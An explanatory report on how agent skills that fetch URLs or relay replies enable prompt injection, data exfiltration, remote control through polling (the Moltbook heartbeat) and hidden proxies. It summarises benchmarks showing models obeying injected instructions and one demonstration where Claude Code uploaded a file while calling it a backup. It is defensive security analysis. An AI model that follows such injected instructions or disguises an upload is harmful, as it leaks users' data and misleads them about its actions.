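# Agent skills that fetch URLs and relay responses: how they cause harm, why classifiers miss them, and what defends against them

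## What is an agent skill, and what does installing one allow?

An agent skill is a folder of instructions that an AI agent loads when a task calls for it. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command-line shell, a browser or a file system. People write skills to avoid explaining the same procedure in every session, such as how to fill in a PDF form or how their team drafts release notes. The instructions are ordinary prose and can direct the agent to do anything its tools permit, including requesting a web address, acting on the reply and sending local data to that address. A skill that looks up exchange rates has to request an address and use the reply, so such a step is weak evidence about whether a skill is safe.

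Anthropic introduced the format for its Claude models on 16 October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. It published the format as an open standard on 18 December, and stewardship has since passed to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*). Other companies adopted it quickly. The day after the standard's release, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) found Cursor, GitHub and VS Code on its home page, and he later added in an update that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had joined them by 20 December. The standard's *Client Showcase* lists at least 33 supporting products, including Google's Gemini CLI.

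Skills spread through registries, public sites where authors publish them and users install them. Vercel's registry, skills.sh, lets users install a skill with a single command (*The Agent Skills Directory*). ClawHub serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. SkillsMP indexes skill files from code repositories. Several research groups have counted the skills on these sites. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collects the early figures, *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) follows ClawHub through the spring and summer of 2026, and *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest totals.

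| Date | What the count covers | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | One marketplace | 15,082 | Pandey and colleagues |
| January 2026 | The same marketplace | 73,193 | Pandey and colleagues |
| March 2026 | Unique skills on three platforms and GitHub | 238,180 | Pandey and colleagues |
| 20 March 2026 | ClawHub listings | 33,399 | Xiong and Zhang |
| 22 June 2026 | ClawHub listings | 65,175 | Xiong and Zhang |
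| 14 July 2026 | ClawHub listings | 68,096 | Xiong and Zhang |
| Published November 2026 | ClawHub skills collected | 85,130 | Yang and colleagues |
| Published November 2026 | Skill files in SkillsMP's index | over 4 million | Yang and colleagues |

The ClawHub total is the number of packages on one registry, while the SkillsMP total is the number of files in an index. Authors copy skills between repositories, so SkillsMP's four million files probably contain far fewer distinct skills. ClawHub kept growing, but new listings peaked in March 2026 and had dropped to a fraction of that rate by May.

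### The folder and how an agent loads it

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a skill to have only one file, SKILL.md. The file starts with a header of labelled fields, which must include a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024 characters. The description should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow the header and can be in any format. The skill's folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates.

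Most skills are short. In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 138,133 distinct SKILL.md files from 20,556 public repositories and found a median length of 169 lines, or 687 words. At least 14.4% of the files contained explicit signs that an AI had written them.

An agent loads a skill in three stages, so that a large collection does not crowd out the conversation. Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the developer documentation, works through the example of a skill for PDF files:

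1. At startup, the agent's software puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation. Each skill costs about 100 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.
2. A user asks for a summary of a PDF. The model judges that the request matches the description, and reads the whole of SKILL.md. The specification recommends keeping this text under 5,000 tokens.
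3. The agent opens other files only if the instructions and the task lead to them. A guide to filling in forms stays unread when there is no form to fill in.

At the second stage, the model judges which skill matches the task, so the right skill may not load. Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, calls this matching probabilistic and notes that a user can also start a skill by name. Because a skill's author writes its description, they have a good deal of influence over when the agent picks it.

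Unlike a skill's other files, scripts normally run without the agent reading them, and only their output enters the model's context (the text it is working from). Anthropic presents this as efficient, and it is, because the code uses no tokens however long it is, and the script behaves the same way each time. But a script can print "Validation passed" after doing something else entirely, and the model receives only that message. Destefanis points out that an agent can also open a script and read it as a reference document, so a careful user or agent can override this default.

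Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the manual for the coding agent Claude Code, describes two more features that matter for security. Once a skill loads, its instructions stay in the conversation for the rest of the session. A skill's author can also mark a line of SKILL.md as a shell command. Claude Code runs the command and replaces the line with the output before passing the text to the model, so the model never receives the command itself. An administrator can turn off this second feature.

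### Borrowed authority

Installing a skill means copying a folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. The skill gains no new privileges, but according to Pandey and colleagues, its instructions can now direct an agent that already has access to a shell, files, a network connection and often the user's passwords or access keys. Security researchers call such standing permissions ambient authority. Any instruction that reaches the agent can use them, regardless of who wrote it.

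The danger is the confused deputy problem, long known in computer security, in which a program misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. A skill's author has no access to a user's files, but the agent does, and the author can use the skill to instruct the agent to read those files and send them elsewhere.

The harm a skill can do therefore depends heavily on where it runs. On the Claude API, which developers use to build Claude into their own programs, skills run in a container with no network access. In Claude Code, they have the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. In the claude.ai app, access varies with the settings. The same instruction to upload a file to an outside server fails on the API but can succeed in Claude Code.

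Many agents read standing instructions at startup from files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Li and colleagues observe that a skill that can write to the file system can also edit these files, and so change how the agent behaves in sessions where the skill never loads.

Earlier ways of extending language models had tighter limits. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, had to list their operations in a structured manifest, ran on the provider's servers and went through review before publication. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect models to outside services, kept the structured operations but dropped the review requirement, and its servers can run on the user's machine. Skills replaced the structured interface with prose, which made them easy for non-programmers to write but removed the list of operations that defined what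 an extension could do.

Li and colleagues describe the resulting problem using two sets. *A* is all the actions open to the agent, and *D* is the actions that a skill declares in its description and header. The user sees *D* and whatever part of the instructions they read, but the skill can direct the agent to take any action in *A*. The difference, *A* \ *D*, is authority that the user has handed over without being told, and the approval carries over to later sessions. This is a fair description of the worst case, but some agents ask before they run a command, which gives a user who reads the request another chance to refuse.

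Some skills no longer need to be copied. On 24 November 2026, Anthropic announced that MCP servers can supply skills directly to Claude, according to Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias*. The feature is in beta, but Shopify, HubSpot and Atlassian already supply skills this way. The user installs nothing separately, and the instructions change whenever the provider updates the server, so there is no fixed folder to inspect beforehand. Anthropic's announcement did not include details of how anyone reviews the instructions.

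### The allowed-tools field

The header of SKILL.md can include an `allowed-tools` field, which the specification marks as experimental and defines as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run". A reader could easily mistake this list for a limit on which tools the skill can use.

In Claude Code, the agent can use the tools a skill lists without asking the user, but only during the turn that invoked the skill. It can still call all other tools under the user's ordinary settings. A skill that lists only the version-control program git can still include instructions to contact a website, though the agent may have to ask the user first. Anthropic warns in its manual that a skill can grant itself broad tool access by listing tools, and advises users to review a project's skills before marking its folder as trusted.

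Claude Code does have a field that restricts tools. Those listed under `disallowed-tools` are unavailable while the skill is active, until the user sends another message. But Anthropic added this field itself, and it isn't part of the open standard. The skill's author also fills it in, so it protects more against accidents than against attackers. Support for `allowed-tools` is uneven too. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's own Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores the field. Few authors use it, and Pandey and colleagues found that more than half of those who do understate what their skill can do.

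### Why prompt injection is harder to spot in a skill

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user did not intend. It is direct when the attacker's text goes into the model's instructions, and indirect when it arrives in content the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page. Skills allow both, because a hostile author can write a harmful step into SKILL.md, and an otherwise harmless skill can send the agent to a page where someone else has put one.

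Many defences against indirect injection try to distinguish instructions from data. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, the page is data, and an instruction in it to forward the user's files is out of place. A filter can look for such instructions. Li and colleagues explain that database software enforces the same distinction more strictly. A parameterised query sends the command and the values through separate channels, so nothing a visitor types into a form can become a command.

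Within days of the format's launch, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) pointed out in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* that every line of a skill is an instruction for the agent to follow. A defence that works by finding instructions inside data therefore cannot single out the malicious ones. Yang and colleagues give the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose final step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. That step has the same form as the legitimate ones above it. A reviewer could object to it only by knowing who controls the address or whether the user wants the file sent there, and the step includes neither fact.

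A reviewer can compare a skill's instructions with its description, and some scanners try to do this. But the format does not require a description precise enough to check the instructions against. For example, "Summarises spreadsheets" does not rule out a validation step.

It is less clear how much weight a model gives a skill's text compared with the user's own words. Li and colleagues hold that the standard places an active skill at the level of the operator, the business or developer who deploys the agent. The published specification assigns no such rank, and Claude Code adds the skill's instructions to the conversation as a message. Li and colleagues also say that models differ in how they resolve conflicts between a skill and a user.

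Anthropic considers skills that fetch data from external URLs particularly risky, because the response may contain malicious instructions and may change after the user has checked the skill. A fetched web page is data, and a filter can treat it with suspicion. But if the skill contains an instruction to do whatever the page directs, that instruction comes from a source the user chose to install, so following the page counts as carrying out the task.

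## How can fetching a URL and relaying the reply cause harm?

Consider a skill for travel expenses that directs the agent to look up the day's exchange rate on a website and write the converted total into a report. It contains a fetch-and-relay instruction, meaning an instruction to request a URL and pass something on, either the reply or the user's own data. The job takes six steps:

1. Something triggers the request. Here it is the user's question, but it can also be a timer that runs while the user is away.
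2. The agent sends the request. This one needs only two currency codes, but the address, headers and body of a web request have room for much more, such as the whole receipt.
3. Whoever controls the address decides what comes back, and can send different replies to different visitors or on different days.
4. The reply reaches the agent. It usually enters the model's context as text, beside the skill's instructions. Some skills save it straight to a file or run it as a program, and then the model may never read it.
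5. The agent acts on the reply. It should take a single number from the page, but if the page also contains a request to do something else, the agent may do that too.
6. The result goes into a file, to the user or to another agent.

Fetching a URL can cause harm through what the agent receives or what it sends. The reply can cause harm when it contains remote instructions, which are text that the agent fetches while the skill runs and then follows as if it were part of the skill. Li and colleagues point out that nothing in the context distinguishes fetched text from the skill's own directives. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything a model receives ends up in one sequence of tokens, and that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its source.

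The request can cause harm even if the reply is blank, because it can carry private data to someone who should not have it. Security researchers call this exfiltration. Li and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security company Mitiga in which a skill sent out a complete codebase within four user interactions and left the audit log empty. Such an upload uses the same network channels as the agent's legitimate traffic.

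### A single fetch of documentation or settings

Linking to documentation saves a skill's author from copying it and gives the agent the current version, but it also lets anyone who can edit the linked page influence what the agent does.

Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. An integration guide on the web contained instructions in one-pixel type, so a user who opened the page to check it would probably have seen only ordinary documentation. Google's Gemini model read the instructions, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by having a second agent open a malicious site in a browser. The demonstration did not depend on a skill, but a skill that linked to the guide would lead an agent to the same instructions.

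A fetched configuration file can do similar damage even if it contains no instructions, because it can determine which server the agent contacts next. The *Agent Skills Threat Model* from SafeDep, a company that checks software packages, lists "Remote Configuration Fetching" as a threat, in which a skill has the agent load its configuration from an attacker's address.

In a more direct version, the skill has the agent download code and run it immediately, so the model never reads the code. Li and colleagues note that someone reviewing the skill doesn't see the code either, because the skill file contains only the download instruction.

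### Polling: the Moltbook heartbeat

Polling means requesting the same address on a schedule to see whether the reply has changed. The best-documented case is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Most of its members run on OpenClaw, whose scheduler, called the heartbeat, wakes the agent at intervals to work through a list of tasks.

*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. The user sends the agent a link to a skill file on Moltbook's website. The file contains commands that save the skill and its companion files to the user's machine. It also contains an entry for the agent to add to its own task list, which instructs it to fetch the heartbeat file from moltbook.com and follow it if four hours have passed since the last check.

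Researchers at the security company Snyk analysed that heartbeat file. The part that Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, reproduce takes the agent through three actions:

1. The agent asks the website for the skill's current version number and compares it with the saved copy.
2. If there is a newer version, the agent downloads the skill file and the heartbeat file again and overwrites the copies on the user's machine.
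3. The agent asks the website whether a human has claimed its account. It includes its Moltbook API key, the password that identifies it to the site.

The rest of the checklist has the agent read its feed and perhaps comment or post.

This design gives the site's operator two ways to change what the agent does. The operator can edit the heartbeat file, because the entry in the task list has the agent follow whatever that file contains at the time. The operator can also publish an update that replaces the installed skill, and the new text stays on the machine after the check ends. The download command writes the reply straight to disk, and neither the user nor the model has to read it first.

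The API key creates a separate problem because the agent has to put it into the command in plain text. The key therefore passes through the model's context, where later text could lead the agent to repeat it. This key controls only a Moltbook account, but agents do leak such credentials. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports API keys and login tokens in material that agents had posted on the site. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes private messages in which agents had shared OpenAI API keys.

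A skill can be dangerous even if its developer means no harm. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, audited a Moltbook skill on ClawHub and found no clear evidence of intentional harm, but called the instruction to fetch and follow remote text a significant risk. The skill lets an agent take part in a social network, as intended. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the site's operator could hijack its entire user base, which they put at 1.5 million, by publishing malicious instructions. An intruder who gained control of the remote file could do the same.

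About 1.5 million agents were registered, but far fewer were probably following the file. Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them and nothing to stop a script from registering millions more. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 active agents, and Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 120,811 that had posted by 9 March. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that nearly every linked account on the social network X belonged to just one agent, which is hard to reconcile with Wiz's average of 88 agents per owner. Their conclusion that there were no bot farms seems too confident, since 71% of those X accounts had neither a picture nor a biography and one person could have opened many of them. Even 17,000 owners would be a lot of people to expose to changes in one text file.

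Moltbook's operator changed the instructions repeatedly, for ordinary reasons, and Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of the files to study what followed. On 5 February the site shortened the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes. Around 1 March it rewrote the heartbeat file to tell agents not to post just because time had passed. Daily posts then fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616. Some of that fall may have been a temporary surge wearing off, because the site had averaged only about 12,000 posts a day in the week before 25 February. The comparison also covers only four days after the change.

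Zerhoudi and colleagues found that general advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect while it was in a reference file. After it became a step in the heartbeat checklist, the share of comments with upvotes rose slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%. So the operator could influence agents across the site by editing a file, though not precisely. These were also mild requests that suited the site's purpose, and agents might have refused a harmful one.

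The operator can change too. On 10 March Meta agreed to buy Moltbook, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). An agent's task list identifies the site by its address rather than its owner, so a sale can transfer control over the instructions without any new decision by the user.

### What the user sees of a background check

When an agent makes a single fetch, the user has asked for something and may be watching. OpenClaw's heartbeat runs without a user request, in the same session as the user's conversation, and by default the chat window does not show the prompt that starts it or the tools the agent uses. If the agent decides that nothing needs attention, the user sees nothing, but the content the agent read can still be in the session when the user next asks a question.

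*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) tested the consequences on a private replica of Moltbook. The researchers planted posts that contained false claims but no instructions to the agent. Some recommended a software version with a known security flaw, and others cited a research paper that did not exist. Five OpenClaw agents with different personalities read the posts during heartbeats and then answered a user's question on the same subject.

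The posts worked best when they appeared to come from a moderator and all the comments agreed. Under those conditions, the agent with a bold personality gave misleading advice 61% of the time and the sceptical one 17%. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the moderator's status, which makes the attack harder to prevent because creating several accounts is easier than becoming a moderator.

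In a second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the user asked the agent to save the session's findings and then started a new session. When the request was most explicit, the agents saved the false claim 91% of the time and later gave misleading advice 76% of the time. Access to web search cut the rate of misleading advice to 42%. Without a request to save, nothing carried over to the new session. The saved claim may no longer include its source, in which case the user receives it as the agent's own knowledge.

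All five agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that others have since surpassed, and a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. A fix proposed in February would remove uneventful heartbeats from the session record, but it would not separate background reading from the user's conversation. The rates may therefore be out of date, but content fetched in the background can probably still reach the user's screen wherever an agent uses the same session for background reading and conversation.

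### A dishonest operator or a poisoned page

The planted posts in that experiment could appear on a site whose owner is honest. Unlike a dishonest operator, who controls the address and can change the reply at will, an attacker on such a site only needs permission to contribute. They could post in a forum, file an issue in a code repository or write a product review. The skill then retrieves the poisoned text while working as its author intended. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of the skills on ClawHub fetched third-party content, and they describe many of these skills as benign by design.

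Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026), which reviews skills for the skills.sh registry, audited the Moltbook skill. It rated the operator's power to replace the skill's files as a medium risk and exposure to other members' posts as a low one. That order makes sense if risk is judged by the text's authority, since the skill tells the agent to follow the heartbeat file but only to read the posts. But anyone with an account can write a post, whereas a single operator controls the file.

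*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Riegler and Gautam that found 506 attempted prompt injections on Moltbook in 72 hours, including 60 copies of the same post from one source. Attackers used posts of this kind to ask agents for an upvote, a follow or a command that would include the agent's own credentials. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that some agents complied but does not say how many.

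Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open, so anyone could edit any existing post without logging in. Someone who had read a post and judged it safe therefore could not assume that their agent would find the same text. The flaw also exposed the API keys of all 1.5 million registered agents, which an attacker could use to post as a well-known agent. Wiz demonstrated edits to posts but did not report any access to the heartbeat file. It reported the flaw on the evening of 31 January, and Moltbook fixed it within about three hours.

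Trusting the operator can reasonably address the first problem but not the second. Even if a user knew Moltbook's founder personally, their agent could still be reading a stranger's instructions every half hour.

### How polling compares with a malware command server

Ordinary malware often makes an infected computer contact a command-and-control server at intervals, collect an order and carry it out. Security staff spend much of their time finding and blocking this traffic. An agent that fetches a remote file and follows the instructions in it runs the same loop.

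Unlike malware, though, an agent can receive its orders as a goal in plain language and work out the commands for whatever machine it is on. A malware author has to write each ability into the program or send more code for it. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) write in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* that the operating system never executes the payload of such an attack, which relies instead on the agent's habit of following instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the phrase "natural language malware" and argue that it lets people without technical skills mount attacks.

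A defender may find no malicious code in the skill on disk, and the reply may be readable prose from a site the user chose to join. But plain-language instructions are less dependable than code, because the model may refuse or misunderstand them, and two agents may carry out the same sentence differently.

Hostile skills of this type seem to be rare so far. Etteib and colleagues scanned about 135,000 skills from three registries and confirmed 82 that hid a malicious purpose behind a useful one. Only three of these enrolled the agent with a command server or opened a remote tunnel, compared with 35 that stole credentials and 34 that installed malware. The count covers only skills that were already malicious when the researchers examined them, so it does not measure how many harmless skills would give the same control to someone who took over an address they fetch. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues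 advise developers not to build skills that regularly check a URL for further input, and to leave updates to the registry.

### One intermediary for every query

Etteib and colleagues also found a stock-analysis skill, described as providing market data and a scoring report, that needed no remote instructions. Its text contained the address, port and login details of a proxy, which is a server that passes traffic between a user and the sites they contact. The skill sent every data request through that proxy.

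The proxy's owner could therefore collect the stock symbols a user looked up, identifiers for their portfolio and any session tokens sent with the requests. The owner could also alter the prices sent back. The harmful part of the skill was a single line of configuration. The skill ran no suspicious shell command and read no local files, and Etteib and colleagues rank this pattern among the hardest to find by analysing code.

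A SOCKS5 proxy like this one can't decrypt the encrypted web traffic it forwards, so its owner would normally see only which servers the user contacted and when. Even that would reveal when someone was researching stocks and which data services they used. The owner could read or change the content only if the requests were unencrypted or the software making them accepted a false certificate.

Moltbook's operator could influence an agent's behaviour every few hours, but only if the agent followed the text it fetched. The stock skill's intermediary received requests continuously, and the agent only had to relay the replies, as it was meant to. A false share price does not look like an instruction, so a prompt injection filter would have nothing to detect.

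A changed setting can put an intermediary between an agent and its model. Li and colleagues describe a vulnerability that Check Point Research found in Claude Code (CVE-2026-21852). A project's configuration could change the address to which Claude Code sent its model requests, so that all its traffic, including authentication tokens, went to a server the attacker chose.

Legitimate software often uses intermediaries. Many companies route their employees' AI traffic through a gateway for billing or security, and a translation service receives every sentence it translates. The risk depends on whether users know who receives their queries and have a reason to trust the recipient with the content. The stock skill's users would have had to notice an unexplained address in its instructions to learn that there was an intermediary at all.

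### Passing a reply on unread

Some skills only have the agent pass content along. The agent might display any notice that a service returns, or hand a downloaded file to another agent for processing. If the first agent doesn't read the content, the user or second agent receives it unchecked and may trust it.

When the recipient is a person, the reply can contain false information meant to deceive them. A false renewal notice may be more convincing from someone's own assistant than in an email. The reply can also contain a link, and Willison points out that even a link the user has to click can send stolen information to an attacker. This only works if the data is already in the link's address, but an agent following hostile instructions could put it there.

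When the recipient is another agent, the message can contain instructions, which Li and colleagues call prompt infection. The second agent trusts the channel between agents and acts with its own permissions, although its owner never installed the skill. Li and colleagues infer this scenario from how these systems work, without a measured case involving skills. Such an attack would be hard to trace. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that each organisation in the chain may see only a small oddity, such as an unexpected request, while the instructions spread to companies with no connection to the original site.

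Having the first agent read the message would help only if it recognised a hostile instruction. If the agent summarised the message, it might drop the instruction, but it might also repeat it in its own words, giving the second agent even less reason to be suspicious.

### The lethal trifecta, and what it leaves out

Willison's lethal trifecta is a rule of thumb that a single agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can then put instructions in the content that make the agent send the data out. Willison advises people who combine their own tools to avoid having all three together. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the agent's route for sending data out, but they can't do that for a combination the user has assembled.

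A fetch-and-relay instruction can supply two of the three parts. The request can send data out, and the reply may contain untrusted content. The third part is private data, which an agent on a personal computer usually already has. The security company Palo Alto Networks counts persistent memory as a fourth risk (Fortune, 2026). An attacker can deliver harmless-looking fragments over several days, and the agent may store them and later combine them into instructions. Polling suits this method well because it fetches new replies repeatedly.

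Removing one part of the trifecta has different effects on the four forms:

| Form | No private data within reach | No untrusted content in the reply | No way out except the request itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fetch | Nothing to steal, but the agent can still damage files or give wrong answers | Harmless, if the request carries no private data | Data can leave inside the request, unless its wording is fixed |
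| Polling | Nothing to steal, but the operator can still direct what the agent does | Harmless for as long as every future reply can be trusted | Data can leave a little at a time over many requests |
| One intermediary | Rarely possible, since the queries are often private themselves | Still harmful, because the intermediary receives the queries | Still harmful, because the request is the leak |
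| Unread relay | A false or hostile message still reaches the recipient | Harmless, if the request carries no private data | The recipient may have a way out of its own |

The rule works against the attack Willison had in mind, in which outside text makes an agent steal data, because an agent without access to private data has nothing to steal. But that agent can still delete a folder or post under its owner's name, so removing private data doesn't make any of the four forms harmless.

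Removing the untrusted content is a stronger defense and can make a single fetch or an unread relay safe. But it is hard while the agent keeps fetching live pages, because the user would have to trust the site's operator and everyone who can write on the site. Copying the documentation into the skill's folder solves this for a single fetch, though the copied pages go out of date. Copying doesn't work for polling, which is meant to pick up changes.

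The rule does not cover the stock-analysis skill. The skill's intermediary could learn from the queries even if every price it returned was correct. The agent did not have to read any hostile web content, because the skill's own instructions specified where to send the requests. Anyone applying the trifecta to skills therefore has to count the skill's text as untrusted content.

Relays between agents also make it harder to find the trifecta by checking one agent at a time. A research agent might read the open web but have no access to company files, while an office agent might have the files and an email account but never browse. Neither agent has all three parts on its own, but the office agent does once the research agent passes it a web page unread.

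## Do agents follow harmful instructions in skills?

A harmful instruction in a skill has no effect unless an agent carries it out, and the agent's model can refuse. To measure how often models refuse, researchers add a harmful instruction, called an injection, to an otherwise ordinary skill, give the agent a normal task, and check whether it also carries out the injection.

### The October 2025 demonstration

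An early test showed that such an attack could work but did not measure how often. Schmotz and colleagues took a skill that Anthropic had published for editing PowerPoint files and added a line telling the agent to run a backup script after each edit. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server. When they asked Claude Code to change a slide, it made the change, ran the script and reported that it had made a backup.

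A user would have had to read a long skill file closely to find the added line, and open the script to learn where the backup went. Claude Code asked for permission to run Python commands, and the researchers chose "Yes, and don't ask again". Someone editing slides might well do the same, because the work takes several such commands. That approval also covered the backup script, which was run with Python too, so the upload went ahead without Claude Code asking again.

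In the claude.ai app, network restrictions blocked the upload. The researchers then changed the skill so that Claude's reply included a link whose URL contained a password from the presentation. The password would leak if the user opened the link.

### SKILL-INJECT: how often agents comply

*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with 23 skills and 202 pairs, each combining an injection with a user task. Of these pairs, 76 use obvious injections, which no agent should ever carry out, such as deleting the user's files or encrypting them and removing the originals. The other 126 use contextual injections, such as uploading a backup, which may be right or wrong depending on the setting.

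The researchers tested 12 models in their developers' own coding agents: five from OpenAI in Codex, three from Anthropic in Claude Code and four from Google in Gemini CLI. Each run used an isolated container holding only the task's files. A separate language model then examined the agent's final answer, the files it left behind and a record of its shell commands. An attack counted as successful if this model found evidence that the agent had carried out the injection. The command record matters because an agent may describe an upload as a backup, as Claude Code did in the demonstration.

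For contextual injections, the researchers also varied the agent's standing instructions, adding a security policy that authorised the action in one condition and one that warned against it in another. The table covers the eight models with results for both types of injection.

| Model | Obvious injections | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, warning | Contextual, authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
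| GPT-5.2 | 36.6% | 46.4% | 33.1% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 56.1% | 67.9% | 47.4% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 75.3% | 70.3% | 54.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 40.6% | 42.4% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 51.8% | 38.1% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.8% | 79.1% | 66.9% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.0% | 63.5% | 54.0% | 72.5% |

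Every model carried out more than a third of the obvious injections, and two carried out about three quarters. GPT-4, which is not in the table, had the lowest rate for contextual injections without a policy, at 40.5%. But it completed only a quarter of its ordinary tasks, because many of the skill files were too long for it.

Agents obeyed the obvious injections about as often as the contextual ones. "Obvious" describes an injection's effect, and the wording often made it look like routine work. One skill presented deleting database files as the last step of an integrity check. Others put the harmful part in a script, which an agent can run without reading. This raised the average success rate from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious injections and from 53.8% to 71.8% for contextual ones. Adding a sentence to the skill's description also helped the attacker, probably because the description enters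 the system prompt before the user has asked for anything.

An attacker who can publish several versions of a skill succeeds even more often. Schmotz and colleagues ran each of 36 obvious injections five times, varying the skill, the position of the injected line and the user's task. The share of injections that succeeded at least once ranged from 72.2% for Haiku 4.5 to 97.2% for Sonnet 4.5. Success depended most on the line's position and little on the user's task.

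These percentages are less precise than they look. When the researchers varied only the line's position, Haiku 4.5 carried out 8.3% of the injections in five tries, though its rate for a single try was 35.8%. Extra tries cannot lower the rate if the injections and scoring are the same, but the researchers note that the two measurements used different injections and judges. The rates support the conclusion that all these agents were easy to attack, but they are weak evidence for ranking models a few points apart.

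Skill length does not explain the results either. The PowerPoint and Word skills, the two longest in the benchmark at about 253,000 and 198,000 characters, were the most vulnerable, but every injection tested on an 87,000-character skill for publishing research papers failed. Each skill had its own set of injections, so the effect of length is hard to isolate.

### Why a backup instruction is hard to judge

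Suppose a skill for Word documents tells the agent to upload each edited file to "our central server". If the user's company runs that server, an agent that skips the upload has failed at its job, and someone may lose work. If a stranger controls the server, the upload gives away the document. People install skills to teach an agent procedures it could not have known, so an unfamiliar step is only weak evidence of harm.

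The file's contents matter as well as the address. Schmotz and colleagues give the example of an instruction to share a summary with the team, which is fine for internal documentation but not for a file of passwords. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy under which a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting it comes from. On this view, a model needs information about the data, who will receive it and what the organisation allows, and the skill's text may be wrong about all three.

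An agent could ask the user whenever it was unsure. That would have stopped the upload in the 2025 demonstration if the question had named the server. But if an agent asked about every upload, its user would soon click "don't ask again". The researchers accept this difficulty. They treat the result as ambiguous when an agent follows a skill's instructions and has been given no policy, and as a clear security failure only when the agent acts against a warning.

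The policies were meant to supply the missing context. An agent that applied them perfectly would carry out every authorised action and no forbidden one, giving a gap of 100 percentage points between the last two columns of the table. The widest gap was 25 points, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Opus 4.5 carried out a larger share of the forbidden actions (38.1%) than of the authorised ones (33.1%), so its relatively low attack rate came more from general caution than from telling the two apart.

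The warnings were part of the problem. The warning for the backup injection prohibited transfers to "unapproved destinations" but did not list the approved ones. An agent that believed the skill's description of the destination as "our central server" could conclude that the rule allowed the upload. The authorising policy, by contrast, gave the server's full address. A warning that listed the permitted addresses might have worked better.

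Opus 4.5 sometimes treated the authorising policy as an attack. In one run it set up a code repository as the user asked, but refused to run the skill's extra script and called the policy malicious content made to look authoritative. This was a mistake under the test's rules, but the suspicion was reasonable. For Codex, the policy was in AGENTS.md, a file that a skill with write access can edit. A hostile skill could add a forged authorisation there, and the model would have little basis for telling it from a real one.

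The models were much more suspicious when their only job was to review a skill. The researchers asked them whether they would recommend each of 68 skills with contextual injections. Opus 4.5 recommended 5.9% of these skills and 97.1% of the clean versions, although as a working agent it had carried out about half of the injections. Some of this caution was indiscriminate: Opus recommended only 1.5% of the altered skills even after a policy had authorised the injected action, and Sonnet 4.5 rejected more than half of the clean skills. Still, the difference suggests having a separate model review skills.

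### A second model that cleans the skill

*Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests putting a second model, the guardian, between the agent and its skills. The guardian reads the skill and passes on a version without the instructions it considers harmful.

The guardian has two versions. The static guardian rewrites every skill once, before the session begins, and the agent works from the rewritten files. The dynamic guardian returns cleaned text each time the agent asks to read a skill during the session. This adds a delay but leaves the original files unchanged. In both versions, the guardian ran on the same model as the agent it protected.

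The study paired 48 contextual injections from SKILL-INJECT with user tasks, making 139 combinations. It measured useful work on only 100 of them, because in the other 39 a successful attack could destroy the evidence that the agent had finished its task. The study also tested two system prompt warnings without a guardian. One was a general policy of 48 rules, and the other named the exact attack, which a real defender could not do.

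| Agent model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 36.0% | 80.0% |
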